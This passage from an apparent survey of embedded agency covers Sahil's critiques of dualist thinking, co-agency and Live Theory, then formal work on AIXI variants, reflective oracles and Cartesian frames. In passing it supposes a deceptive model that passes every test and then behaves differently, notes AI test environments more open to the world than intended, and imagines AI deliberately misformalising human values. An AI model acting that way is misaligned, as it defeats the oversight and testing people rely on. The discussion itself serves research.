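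The change of chart doesn't by itself prove that the substrate can't vanish. As a bath drains, one divided by the depth of the water grows without limit, yet the bath empties. Sahil's conclusion also depends on a premise about money, that a payment must leave some physical trace if anyone is to check it or pass it on. That premise is very secure, but it comes from how money works rather than from geometry.

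Sahil sees the same mistake in talk of full common knowledge, where everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. People can keep making more of what they know explicit to one another, but they never complete the series. He would keep track of which substrates can be converted into which others instead of speaking of substrate independence.

More broadly, Sahil objects to studying superintelligence through ideal agents that optimise without limit. In his caricature of the reasoning, growth is central to life and cancer grows fastest, so the most extreme form of life must be "megacancer". No such thing exists, because a cancer destroys what it lives on. He allows that taking a limit is sometimes harmless. A physicist who ignores friction, for instance, can often estimate the error and watch it shrink as a surface gets smoother. In his later talk on Live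 Theory, he says that the simplifications used for superintelligence do not become gradually less accurate in this way. Whether he is right depends on the theorem, so a mathematician would have to check each one to see whether the result for very capable finite agents approaches the result for the ideal agent.

### The simbox fallacy

Sahil calls the second mistake the "simbox fallacy", short for simulation as a box. People say that a character is in a film, a file is in a computer or values are in a mind. The word "in" suggests a container whose contents belong to a separate place, but a file consists of physical states of the machine. People call these states a file because they can handle them somewhat like a paper one. Sahil suggests treating software as a metaphor for hardware, but only to stop people picturing a container. He admits that this view is "ultimately untrue" because it would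 mean that nothing above the hardware is real.

One objection is that someone's senses could be sealed off completely, as in the film *The Matrix*. Sahil replies that such a person, like his player in a headset, is still interacting directly with a real machine. He adds that nobody has direct access to ordinary physics either, and that a persistent physicist in a video game could look beyond the game's local laws and discover the deepest regularities of the real world.

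This last claim is doubtful. If a game gives exactly the same results on every machine, nothing the physicist observes can depend on the machine that runs it. The physicist could learn about the machine only through a leak, such as a hardware fault that changes the game. So a simulation can be part of the world and still hide information about the rest of the world from someone inside it. Sahil's point does change how to think about the boundary in a dualist model. When engineers build that boundary, the assumption that it exists becomes a claim about how well their barriers work, and some AI test environments have been more open to the world than their builders intended.

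Sahil also interprets the question "Are we in a simulation?" more practically, as being about whether everything people have learned and tested so far will turn out to be worse than useless. He thinks people who ask whether an AI model is deceptive are asking the same thing, since a deceptive model might pass every test and then behave quite differently.

Sahil also concludes that things can be real even if people made them up. The novelist Philip K. Dick said that reality is whatever doesn't go away when people stop believing in it. By that definition money isn't real, although lacking it can leave someone hungry. Dick's test still identifies an important property, since a famine would continue if everyone stopped believing in it and a currency wouldn't. Sahil can keep the test without using it to define "real". He sees two opposite errors. One is to hang up a picture of a car in order to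 get one, which treats a car as though it were as easy to produce as a thought. The other is to study customs or values only with methods designed for inert matter.

### High actuation instead of automation

Demski argues that the common view of technology as automation, in which a machine takes over a job, leaves out much of what technology does. Photography automates part of painting, but painting didn't automate any earlier activity. Both let people arrange colours more easily, so "high actuation" describes them both.

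Sahil also complains that "automation" covers two opposite ways of acting without deliberate thought. A tired person can agree to something automatically, and a good dancer can respond to music without thinking about each step, but the dancer is paying close attention. He expects the word to make people picture the tired person. Similarly, he prefers "adaptivity" to "intelligence" because it raises fewer disputes about definitions.

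In that talk, he compares present expectations of AI to those of people who knew only the telegraph. They could see that sending messages over long distances would be useful, but few would have imagined children attending school by video. Both technologies send messages, and the difference came from lower costs, shorter delays, greater bandwidth and wider use. He expects moderately capable AI to transform daily life similarly once it is cheap and everywhere. He thinks that as more of the world becomes adaptive, it will challenge "dualistic" assumptions about mind and matter. A footnote extends the term to habits of thought that are centralised or oriented towards control. This goes well beyond metaphysical dualism, since someone could reject an immaterial mind and still favour central planning.

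### Co-agency

Demski says AI researchers usually imagine general intelligence as something that thrives almost anywhere one puts it. *Co-agency* is the reverse, a property of surroundings in which almost any person thrives. He contrasts a robot superhero who fixes everything with a robotic suit that makes its wearer the superhero. He credits many of these thoughts to another forum user, particlemania.

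The standard definition makes success a property of the agent and leaves the surroundings unspecified, much as a dualist model does. Co-agency can only be measured by looking at a person and their surroundings together, so it resembles the relational view of agency. But its standard of success is the person's welfare, whereas Barandiaran and colleagues take theirs from the system they are classifying.

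Demski extends the idea to what he calls networks of care. The immune system may fight an infection before the person notices it. If the infection gets worse, the person may take medicine, and their family and doctors may help. A theorist can ask which dangers this network handles well without first dividing it into separate agents. Demski describes all AI risks as failures of such networks, either because an AI system does not care about people or because its human users do not. A reader objected that this leaves out incompetence, as when a surgeon who cares about a patient cuts the wrong artery.

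Sahil wants people to use AI to build "soloware", programs suited to one person, instead of doing everything through a general chatbot. He thinks chatbots encourage people to treat a program as a human being, so he suggests calling what people do with them "talkizing", a counterfeit of talking as rationalising is a counterfeit of reasoning. One reader asked whether any test could tell talkizing from talking, other than checking what the speaker is made of. The question is awkward for a critic of dualism, because without such a test the word would just separate humans from machines.

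Other readers doubted that co-agency would last. One liked the idea of tools that empower people but often just wanted AI to do the work, and was unsure how co-agency would fare as AI became far more capable. This reader also noted that hiring an assistant can be part of a person's agency but can leave them struggling with their own paperwork. Another doubted that anyone could steer AI development towards designs that did less to increase its capabilities. A third warned that if every program is custom-made, the cause of a failure will be harder to trace.

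### Live Theory

Sahil also wants to change what a theory is. A general theory carries an insight from one case to others, usually by giving them all the same fixed structure with a few blanks to fill in. Groundless, a community that develops these ideas, gives the example of an email to conference guests. An organiser using a template writes one message and inserts each guest's name after "Dear". The organiser could instead use an email-prompt, which explains informally what the message should achieve, and a language model would write a different email for each guest using the information it has about them.

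In *Live Theory*, researchers would treat concepts the same way. Groundless thinks that no single formal definition will capture "deception", for example, because what counts as deceptive varies so much with context. A researcher would write an informal "theory-prompt" that conveys the insight, and an AI system would combine it with a detailed description of a particular case to produce an analysis suited to it. People would still do the theorising, since Groundless wants to do this without autonomous AI scientists.

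Sahil summarized his core arguments in a list of claims that he called oversimplified. He expects a short period in which AI remains only mildly creative but becomes cheaper, faster and less prone to error. It will be able to turn informal instructions into formal ones, as it does when it writes code from a comment. People will then no longer need one fixed structure that suits everyone, because AI can make a suitable one each time. This conclusion depends much more on low cost and few errors than on the limit to creativity.

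This argument leaves out an advantage of a fixed theory. Its wording is the same everywhere, so a counterexample found in Lima also refutes it in Oslo. If every laboratory has its own version of "deception", a failure in one may not alert the others to a problem. A system that translates between the versions could help, but its own mistakes might then spread to all of them. Sahil's supporters could point to law, where judges apply "reasonable care" to very different cases without a formula. But courts publish their reasons and higher courts correct them, so Live Theory would need a comparable way to explain and correct its judgments.

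A dispute over the beliefs of language models shows what the approach might involve. David Chalmers suggests saying that a model has a "quasi-belief" if people can interpret its behaviour as showing that belief. Sahil objects that "quasi" hides where the resemblance to ordinary belief fails. He would rather have a separate label for each context, with a record of which consequences of ordinary belief hold there. For example, a coding assistant that "believes" a file is in a certain folder may look there first but fail to notice a later message that contradicts this. Separate labels would discourage careless predictions, but a list of old contexts can't be used to predict what will happen in a new one. Chalmers's broader term allows a prediction there, although the prediction will sometimes be wrong.

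### Requests for definitions

Steve Petersen has followed Sahil's work for some time and heard his talk on Live Theory. Petersen wrote that the vision inspired him but that he was eager to see it made more concrete. He asked what exactly Sahil means by "sensitivity," a word Sahil uses constantly, usually for something he wants AI systems to have.

Sahil gave his clearest answer to another reader, who thought that a hostile superintelligence would be extremely sensitive to context in pursuing its own goals. He accepts that knowing more about people can make an AI system more dangerous, and says that a personalised torture chamber would probably be worse than an ordinary one. But he defines sensitivity to something as responding to its meaningfulness with caring action. By this definition, an agent moved only by its own goals is insensitive to everyone else's. He doubts that one formal definition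 can cover every use of the word, and hopes that future AI tools will support a "live" definition instead.

This definition answers the objection about the hostile superintelligence, but it relies on "caring" and "meaningfulness", which are no easier to measure. An AI system indifferent to people's goals also becomes insensitive to them by definition, so the definition can't help anyone find out which systems are indifferent. The appeal to a live definition is also a problem, because it uses the disputed method to supply the definition that the method's critics asked for.

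Demski has his own reservations. He left out a passage Sahil wrote for the essay, about humans supplying "potency" through their connection to what is meaningful, because he couldn't construct a version that convinced him. He accepts only part of the argument that a simulated person would look after their simulated body's temperature instead of the computer's temperature, and he sees no good reason to expect, as Sahil does, that AI systems will be slow to become good at protecting themselves. He also points out that the plan would fail if AI systems deliberately formalised people's values incorrectly. The period in which it could work might be brief.

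Newer statements have not removed the difficulty. *Autostructures*, a November 2025 call for volunteer researchers, offers something like an introductory course in Live Theory, but one reader complained that it did not say in a few plain words what it was. A more conventional attempt came out of the AI Safety Camp project. *Collaborating with Sahil K to develop a DAG formalism to express instrumentality* is a funding application to build a mathematical language of diagrams and arrows in which purposes would have the same standing as causes. It describes planned work and reports no results.

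### What could be tested

Researchers could test the starting forecast by tracking what particular changes, such as turning a written description into a working program, cost an ordinary user each year. Demski also suggests that software subscriptions might slowly disappear because firms could make their own software. A reader replied that firms mostly pay for someone to run and fix the software, so subscriptions should survive even if programs cost nothing to write. Researchers could use sales figures to check which of them is right.

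Researchers could test Live Theory by giving one group of engineers a fixed explanation of a safety problem and another group explanations that an AI system had adapted to their work. Both groups would then judge new cases, including some to which the original insight doesn't apply. The adapted explanations would have to help people recognise those exceptions as well as find more uses for the insight. Co-agency is mainly an aim for designers, but researchers could measure how well people perform with a tool and again after losing it, to see whether the tool builds their abilities or replaces them.

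Other parts of the programme need proofs. Sahil hopes to prove that there is a trade-off between learning about the world and controlling it. For instance, someone who holds a thermometer at 21 degrees can no longer use it to find out how warm the room is. He has also sketched a theorem that would make the creation of new values central to how an agent coordinates with itself. Nobody can look for a counterexample to these results until he states their assumptions exactly.

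His advice to avoid "in" and "substrate independence" is a proposal about how to think. No measurement could show whether a file is really in a computer, because people who disagree about the word "in" expect the same events. The advice could still be useful if it led an engineer to check what else a test machine was connected to.

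## Whether a theory of rational choice can do without the separation

The separation of agent from environment might be an idealisation, like a frictionless surface, that theorists can remove once their mathematics improves, or it might be necessary for any theory of choice, as Pearl's argument about interventions suggests. One way to find out is to remove the separation from AIXI, the most exact dualist model, and see which theorems still hold.

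Two gaps in AIXI motivate most of this work. None of its hypotheses contains AIXI itself or a second AIXI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still lists both as shortcomings, though it adds that recent work has addressed them.

### Joint AIXI

Critics often say that AIXI cannot work as an embedded agent. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) tried to prove this in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. In a forum post of the same title, Wyeth (2025) wrote that he had been unable to find a solid formal proof.

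They began with the most direct repair, which they call joint AIXI. AIXI's hypotheses take the agent's actions as input and predict only percepts. In joint AIXI, each hypothesis predicts the whole history, actions included. The universal distribution ξ_U is a weighted sum of all such hypotheses that a computer can approximate from below:

ξ_U(a₁e₁…aₜeₜ) = Σ(i) wᵢ · νᵢ(a₁e₁…aₜeₜ)

Here νᵢ is a hypothesis and wᵢ is its starting weight. To find out what an action would bring, the agent conditions on it:

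P(eₜ | history, aₜ) = ξ_U(history, aₜ, eₜ) / ξ_U(history, aₜ)

Joint AIXI then plans as AIXI does. The denominator is never zero, because ξ_U gives every finite history positive probability. Joint AIXI therefore avoids the division by zero that can stop an agent in the five-and-ten problem.

But conditioning on an action also changes the weights of the hypotheses. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight. Under the first, the reward is always 1 and the agent goes left 90% of the time. Under the second, the reward is always 0 and the agent goes left 10% of the time. The direction doesn't affect the reward under either hypothesis, so AIXI's expected reward would be 0.5 either way. For Joint AIXI, going left is evidence for the first hypothesis, so its expected reward is 0.9 if it goes left and 0.1 if it goes right, and it goes left. Wyeth and Hutter accordingly describe its beliefs as a form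 of evidential decision theory.

In an aside, they describe another mixture, whose weights change only according to how well each hypothesis predicts percepts. They say it seems to take some account of both causal and evidential reasoning, but they do not develop it into an agent.

### The copy environment

The simplest test considered is an environment with two actions, 0 and 1, in which the reward always equals the action. An agent that learned this rule would choose 1 every time.

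AIXI's mixture can't go long without learning the rule. If the shortest program for copying has 10 bits, its weight is 1/1,024. That program predicts every percept perfectly, so the mixture always gives the series of percepts a probability of at least 1/1,024. The mixture therefore can't give each correct percept a probability of only 0.9 for 66 steps, because the probability of the series would then be below 1/1,024.

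The joint distribution has no such lower bound. Wyeth and Hutter use a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane to show that, for some series of actions, the probability that this distribution gives to the copied percepts shrinks to zero. Kusum (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that the 2011 proof uses the predictor's own forecasts to choose the bits that the predictor will then see copied. Infinitely often, the predictor gives the correct copy a probability at least a fixed amount below 1.

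Normalising the predictor ξ_U removes this failure. The probabilities that ξ_U gives to the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1, and normalising divides each by their sum. For example, 0.5 and 0.3 become 0.625 and 0.375. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the normalised version learns to predict every deterministic computable environment, whatever actions the agent takes, provided the percepts never stop. They doubt that it also learns environments that involve chance, but they leave the question open.

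Together, the two theorems imply that the original predictor fails in the copy environment because it leaves some probability unassigned, as if the history might end at that point. If it had assigned that probability to the wrong percept instead, normalising would not have been enough to fix the forecasts. Martin and colleagues interpreted the missing probability as the agent's chance of death. Normalising therefore restores learning but stops the agent from representing its own death in this way.

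The failure also depends on a worst-case choice of actions. Wyeth and Hutter assume the worst case because joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, which makes it difficult to guarantee anything about its actions. But the agent chooses its own actions and may never produce such a series. If it always chose 1, the whole history would be computable and ξ_U would learn it. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but nobody knows whether joint AIXI would behave well in reasonable environments.

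Wyeth and Hutter conclude that the difficulty of proving anything about joint AIXI justifies Hutter's original decision to give the environment its own mixture. This supports the separation as a way to get proofs, but a different kind of hypothesis might make proofs possible without it.

### Reflective oracles

Adding AIXI to its own list of hypotheses does not help, because the best agent for the longer list is even harder to compute. Kusum describes the same regress for predictors. Suppose every machine can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can. If the oracle's answers are deterministic, the best predictor of those machines is still harder to compute than the machines are.

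Machines that do the opposite of what is predicted about them are an obstacle here. Suppose machine T queries the oracle about whether T is more likely to output 1 than 0, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. An oracle that always gives the same answer to this query is wrong, whichever answer it gives. A *reflective oracle* may answer at random when the two probabilities are exactly equal. If it answers yes half the time, T outputs 1 half the time, so the probabilities are equal and the random answer is allowed.

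In general, the oracle receives a machine, an input and a number p. It must answer yes if the machine outputs 1 with a probability greater than p and no if the probability is less than p, but it may randomise if the two are equal. The machine can consult the same oracle. If the machine sometimes runs forever without producing an output, the oracle divides the missing probability between the possible outputs.

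An agent can use the oracle's answers to predict another agent without running it. It asks whether the probability is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Ten answers narrow the probability to a range of 1/1,024. Without the oracle, two agents that tried to predict each other by simulation would never finish. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, compare this to a scene in *The Princess Bride*. Vizzini tries to work out which of two cups Westley has poisoned by guessing what Westley thinks Vizzini thinks.

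Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015. That year, Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Taylor used one to build a reflective version of AIXI, whose hypotheses are machines that can consult the oracle. This agent is no harder to compute than its hypotheses, so those hypotheses can include environments that contain agents as powerful as it is.

The first proof that reflective oracles exist gave no way to compute one. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed in 2016 that at least one is limit-computable. Reflective AIXI therefore has an algorithm that can be stopped at any time to give an action, and longer runs give better results. Wyeth and Hutter consider this better than any result proved for AIXI, which may be harder to compute unless nearly best actions are good enough. So including the agent in its own hypotheses can make it easier to approximate, although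 nobody can say how long a good approximation would take.

### Agents that learn to predict each other

Reflective oracles also solve an old problem in game theory. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that Bayesian players in a repeated game learn to predict each other if their beliefs have a "grain of truth", meaning they give some probability to what the other players actually do. Play then comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing only its own strategy. But each player's best strategy depends on its beliefs about the others, so it was hard to find a large set of strategies that included the best responses to beliefs about which strategies in the set the others use.

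Wyeth and colleagues prove that the strategies a machine can compute with a reflective oracle form such a set, which also includes every computable strategy. In the game of matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Players who care mostly about the next round end up choosing heads or tails almost as if they were tossing fair coins. In a related result, players who use Thompson sampling come to play nearly the best responses to one another, even though they start without knowing the game or that other players exist.

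The theorems assume that all the players use the same reflective oracle, but different oracles can disagree. If a machine queries its oracle for the output it is more likely to produce and then produces that output, an oracle that always predicts 1 is correct about the machine, and so is one that always predicts 0. Similarly, if two drivers have different oracles, one could expect everyone to drive on the left while the other expects everyone to drive on the right, and both would be equally consistent. Wyeth and colleagues admit that the assumption of a shared oracle is hard to justify. They find it more reasonable for one agent's beliefs about itself and its environment, and they speculate that it might also suit members of a common culture.

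Kusum has since proved that a predictor with a reflective oracle learns the copying rule on every sequence that obeys it, including those that defeat the ordinary universal distribution. The proof uses a hybrid hypothesis that applies the copying rule to the percepts and repeats the predictor's own forecasts for everything else. The reflective oracle makes this hybrid one of the predictor's own hypotheses, so the predictor's total loss can exceed the hybrid's by only a fixed amount. Since the two make the same forecasts about the actions, the difference in loss comes entirely from the copied percepts, and the predictor has to learn to copy. Without the oracle, the hybrid may not be among the predictor's hypotheses, because the predictor's forecasts are harder to compute than its hypotheses are.

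Kusum's result also covers rules that involve chance, such as a percept that copies the action 80% of the time. Whether the same holds for the ordinary predictor is still an open question. The result also implies that if the description of the rule and a fixed constant total 20 bits, the expected number of forecasts that miss by more than 0.1 is at most 693. These theorems are about prediction, so they do not show that an agent would explore enough or choose well.

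### Self-AIXI

When AIXI plans, it assumes that it will choose the best action at every later step. In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues replaced this assumption with Self-AIXI, an agent that is uncertain about its own policy. It has one mixture over environments, ξ, and another over policies, ζ. As Wyeth and colleagues define it, the agent picks the present action with the highest expected reward, averaging over the later actions that ζ predicts.

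Suppose going right brings a guaranteed reward of 0.6, while going left leads to a second choice, between rewards of 1 and 0. AIXI goes left because it expects to take the 1. If Self-AIXI predicts that it is equally likely to choose either reward, it values going left at only 0.5, so it goes right. Once its record suggests that it will take the 1 nine times out of ten, it values going left at 0.9 and goes left. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that people plan somewhat like this, because they make plans without knowing which strategy they will follow.

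Self-AIXI therefore has a term for its future behaviour that AIXI lacks. In principle, it could predict that it would choose badly after eating a mushroom. But its later actions still come from its rule, and no theorem about Self-AIXI covers the case where a mushroom changes that rule.

The original work on Self-AIXI suggested that the agent would come to act like AIXI. The argument assumed that the agent's own policy was among the policies it considered, but the work did not construct a set of policies for which this was true. Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct one. The argument also needs a technical condition on how the agent would behave after histories that its own policy would never produce, and nobody has shown that any pair of policy and environment classes satisfies this condition.

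Part of the separation remains in Self-AIXI's starting weights. Wyeth and Hutter describe the weight of a policy and environment together as the product of their separate weights. Self-AIXI therefore learns nothing about its environment by learning about its own policy. If a twin is in the next room, Self-AIXI must learn the twin's behaviour from percepts.

### Universes that contain similar agents

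*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* removes this independence. Its agents assign weights to *universes*, which are complete accounts of how the agent and everything around it behave and learn. An *embedded Bayesian agent* uses these weights to predict both its percepts and its own actions. Its actions can therefore be evidence about other agents.

Two agents have a *functional similarity* if their policies share information. This may be true of AI systems built from the same model, organisms that share genes, or agents that independently found the same solution to a problem. The paper measures similarity by how much two programs can be compressed together. Suppose two robots each have a program of 1,000 bits. A universe that contains both takes about 2,000 bits to describe if the programs are unrelated, but only about 1,000 bits, plus a short instruction to run the program twice,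 if they are identical. A prior that favours short descriptions therefore gives far more weight to the universe with identical robots. The paper proves that such a prior always creates some shared information between the agent's policy and its environment, though the amount may be small.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an embedded Bayesian agent that recognises its twin cooperates. The same reasoning applies to imperfect copies. Let q be the probability that the other robot makes the same choice as Emmy. With the same payoffs as before, her expected rewards are

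cooperate: 3q

defect: q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − 3q

She should cooperate if q is greater than 2/3, where q comes from her beliefs about which universe she is in. This is an evidential answer to Demski and Garrabrant's question about things that merely resemble Emmy.

The paper also defines two counterparts to the Nash equilibrium. In an *embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is best given the true similarities between the agents. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is best given its beliefs about those similarities. The paper proves that embedded Bayesian agents come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium if their beliefs have a grain of truth, and it uses reflective oracles to meet this condition. The distinction matters because beliefs about untried actions can stay wrong. If Emmy always defects, she gets no direct evidence about what her twin would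 do if she cooperated.

A causal decision theorist would reject the way these agents choose. Joint AIXI went left because going left was evidence of a good outcome, even though under neither of its hypotheses would going left cause a reward. Embedded Bayesian agents also treat their own actions as evidence. Their defenders can reply that the correlation between the twins' choices is not accidental, because the same program produces both. But conditional probability doesn't distinguish a shared program from any other source of correlation. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* argues that evidential reasoning is rational for embedded agents, and its convergence theorem shows what that reasoning leads to, but someone could accept the theorem and still think the agents choose for the wrong reason.

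### An agent made of bits in its world

All these agents still have a planner that the environment cannot damage. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes that planner in stages. It starts from Shane Legg's measure of intelligence, which scores a policy by its reward across all computable environments, weighted toward simple ones. AIXI gets the highest score, but a machine built to its definition would compute forever and never act. Orseau and Ring therefore add Stuart Russell's idea of bounded optimality, in which the goal is to find the best program that a particular machine can run in the time available.

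Next, they put the agent's code and memory into the environment. At each step, the agent proposes the policy it will use next, and the environment returns the policy the agent will actually have. The formula can now represent damage, copying and reprogramming. This change also means that no agent can do well in every environment, because for every agent there is an environment that detects its code, always gives it a reward of 0, and gives all other agents a reward of 1.

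In the last stage, the environment also does the agent's computing. The agent is a section of the world's memory, like one tape of a Turing machine whose other tapes hold everything else. If πₜ is the content of that section at step t, the best starting program is

π* = arg max(π₁) V(π₁)

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ(πₜ) ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

The world's rule ρ gives the probability of each new content. The utility function u assigns a value to the history so far, and γₜ sets how much step t counts. The first program can have at most l bits, the most its programmers are prepared to write. After that, the world determines how much memory and computing time the agent gets.

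Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to fixed rules. The programmer fills in a small square of cells, part of which is the agent's "heart". The utility is 1 for every step in which the heart keeps its pattern, but patterns that move in from outside the square can destroy it. The best square is the one whose heart survives longest on average. Such a square may have to respond to its surroundings in sophisticated ways, but nothing inside it needs to represent the utility function.

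This formula takes a maximum only at the first step, because everything that happens later is physics. Orseau and Ring say that only whoever writes the first program exercises genuine choice, and they add that the programmers are part of the world too. So the separation has moved from the agent to its designer. The arg max compares different first programs as if someone could insert any of them into the same world. Pearl said that this kind of outside intervention would disappear from a model of the whole universe.

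Wyeth and Hutter grant that this model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. The model defines which program is best, but not how that program would learn or what it would believe about itself. Orseau and Ring could answer that they meant to state the goal of AI research exactly, which doesn't require a method for reaching it. Even so, the formula gives very little guidance on how Emmy should reason.

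Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism, published in 2021, also gives the agent no privileged position, but it keeps an account of how the agent should form beliefs. Infra-Bayesian methods replace a single probability distribution with a set of distributions. Kusum describes an earlier version of this idea, in which a model can specify some features of a process and leave the rest open. For example, the model "percepts copy actions" includes every distribution in which they do, however the actions arise. This suits an agent too small to describe its whole world. The physicalist theory adds beliefs about which computations the world is running, including the agent's own program. Wyeth and Hutter leave the theory out of their comparison because it departs further from AIXI.

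### What remains of the separation

Prediction does not need the separation. Kusum's predictor learns rules in sequences that contain both actions and percepts, and embedded Bayesian agents predict themselves along with everything else. Choice does require something to vary freely, because each of these designs still compares alternatives. In joint AIXI, Self-AIXI and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, the agent can predict its own actions but still compares different values of its present one. In Orseau and Ring's design, the first program varies. Assuming free variation during a comparison is much weaker than assuming a permanent boundary with fixed channels, and it is compatible with Pearl's claim that an intervention needs something outside the model.

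The designs that use reflective oracles address the problems of an insider with unlimited computing power, but they do not help with Emmy's small size. Wyeth and Hutter regard unlimited computation as the serious limitation of reflective AIXI and say it is unclear how such an agent would approach self-improvement. An agent that already has unlimited computing power has no obvious reason to want a faster successor. The table compares the five designs that descend from AIXI.

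| Design | What it keeps of the separation | What researchers have proved | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint AIXI | A planner outside its own hypotheses | It can fail to learn copying on hostile action sequences, and a normalised predictor learns every deterministic computable environment | Limited computation, self-modification, and any guarantee about the actions it would really take |
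| Reflective AIXI | A planner that the environment cannot alter | It can consider agents as powerful as itself, and a limit-computable version exists | Limited computation, a clear account of self-improvement, and a reason for agents to share an oracle |
| Self-AIXI | Independent starting weights for policy and environment | With a reflective oracle, its policy can be among those it considers | Limited computation, changes to its decision rule, and a full proof that it comes to act like AIXI |
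| *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* | A present action that the agent can vary while it deliberates | Agents approach subjective embedded equilibria if their beliefs have a grain of truth | Limited computation, and an argument that would persuade a causal decision theorist |
| Space-time embedded intelligence | A designer who chooses the first program | No agent does as well as every other in all environments once they can read its code | An account of how the agent learns or reasons, although the definition allows for limited computation and self-modification |

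## Whether the boundary of an agent is found or chosen

An agent needs something it can vary freely to compare actions, but this does not establish that any particular part of the world belongs to the agent. Sutton and Barto were willing to draw the boundary wherever it suited their model. Other theorists think that some boundaries, at least those of living things, exist whether or not anyone draws them, and that researchers could find them in data or by experiment. The disagreement matters in practice because moving the boundary can change conclusions about what a system controls or is trying to do.

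### Cartesian frames

Garrabrant, who wrote *Embedded Agency* with Demski, later developed a way to calculate what follows from each choice of line. In *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) define a *Cartesian frame* over a set of possible worlds W as

C = (A, E, ·)

Here A is the set of the agent's options and E is the set of possible environments. The dot stands for a table that lists the world, a · e, that results from each option a in each environment e. Within a frame, the agent is separate from its environment, as in any dualist model. But the separation is part of the frame, and many frames can describe the same worlds.

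Suppose Ann is about to cross a lawn. She can take an umbrella or leave it behind, and Ben can turn the sprinkler on or leave it off. If Ann is the agent, the frame is this table:

| | Sprinkler on | Sprinkler off |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | w₁ (dry) | w₂ (dry) |
| No umbrella | w₃ (wet) | w₄ (dry) |

The example adapts one about rain in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, the first forum post in Garrabrant's original series on the subject. Garrabrant (2020), in slides also called *Cartesian Frames*, defines control in two steps. Let S be any set of worlds, such as those in which Ann gets wet.

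Ensure(C) = all S for which some option a gives a · e in S for every e

Prevent(C) = all S for which some option a gives a · e outside S for every e

The agent controls S if it can both ensure S and prevent S. Ann controls whether she carries the umbrella, because she carries it in every world in one row and in no world in the other. She doesn't control whether she gets wet. She can prevent it by taking the umbrella, but she can't ensure it, because Ben may leave the sprinkler off.

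Now let Ann and Ben together be the agent. The same four worlds form a table with four rows and one column:

| | The only environment |
|---|---|
| Umbrella, sprinkler on | w₁ (dry) |
| Umbrella, sprinkler off | w₂ (dry) |
| No umbrella, sprinkler on | w₃ (wet) |
| No umbrella, sprinkler off | w₄ (dry) |

The team does control whether Ann gets wet, since it can choose w₃ or avoid it. The four worlds form 16 possible sets. Ann alone controls two of them, and the team controls 14, all except the empty set and the set of all four worlds. If both choices belong to the environment instead, the agent controls none. The physical situation is the same in all three cases, which differ only in which choices count as the agent's. Garrabrant and colleagues call moving a choice out of the agent "externalizing" and moving one into it "internalizing".

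The line also affects what the agent can observe. In this theory, an agent can observe a fact if it can make its choice depend on that fact. If Ann sees the sprinkler before she decides, she has two more options: taking the umbrella only if the sprinkler is on, and taking it only if the sprinkler is off. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* proves that no agent can both observe and control the same fact, provided at least one environment is possible. If Ann could do both, she could adopt the policy of having the sprinkler off if it is on and on if it is off, and no world fits that policy. So when Ben joins the team, the agent gains control of whether the sprinkler is on and can no longer observe it.

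The description's level of detail matters too. If it records only whether Ann ends up wet or dry, her table has "dry, dry" in the top row and "wet, dry" in the bottom row. She now controls nothing the description mentions, although the boundary is where it was at first.

The theory of Cartesian frames assumes that the agent is free to choose. Its definitions allow a frame in which a stone's options are to stay where it is and to roll. Cartesian frames therefore show what follows from drawing the agent's boundary in one place rather than another, but they give no reason to prefer either place.

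### Agency relative to a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that the describer's choices determine whether something is an agent. They begin with the conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues, but count adaptivity as a separate condition, which makes four. They argue that checking any of the four requires first making a choice that the system does not settle. They call the four choices together a reference frame.

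An agent must be an individual with a boundary, but most systems have several plausible boundaries. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or as an object, depending on the activity. Nan Jiang gives a similar example of a learning program that processes its observations with a neural network. The agent could be the whole network or only its last few layers, with the earlier layers belonging to the environment. Jiang showed that important quantities, including the best policy, can depend on which boundary the researcher picks.

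An agent must also be the source of its actions, as a bird is the source of its wingbeats. A wall knocked down by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall. Researchers can try to draw this distinction with a causal model, but the answer may depend on which variables they include.

The third condition is that an agent has goals. Abel and colleagues object that any behaviour can be described as the pursuit of some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. If every outcome has a reward of 0, all behaviour is optimal, so researchers cannot infer a system's goals from its behaviour alone. They have to add a principle, such as a preference for simple goals.

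Finally, an agent must adapt. A fixed policy gives different actions for different inputs, but the rule that maps inputs to actions never changes, so the policy is adaptive only if a change in output counts as adapting.

Abel and colleagues relate their view to Dennett's three ways of predicting what something will do. The physical stance uses its physical properties, and the design stance uses what it was built to do. The *intentional stance* treats it as having beliefs and desires and acting sensibly on them. Someone playing against a chess program cannot follow its circuits but can predict that it will take an undefended queen by assuming it wants to win. Abel and colleagues suggest a similar rule for choosing frames, which is to prefer the one that predicts or explains the most. This rule would exclude a frame that gives the rock a goal, because the goal adds nothing to what gravity already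 lets us predict.

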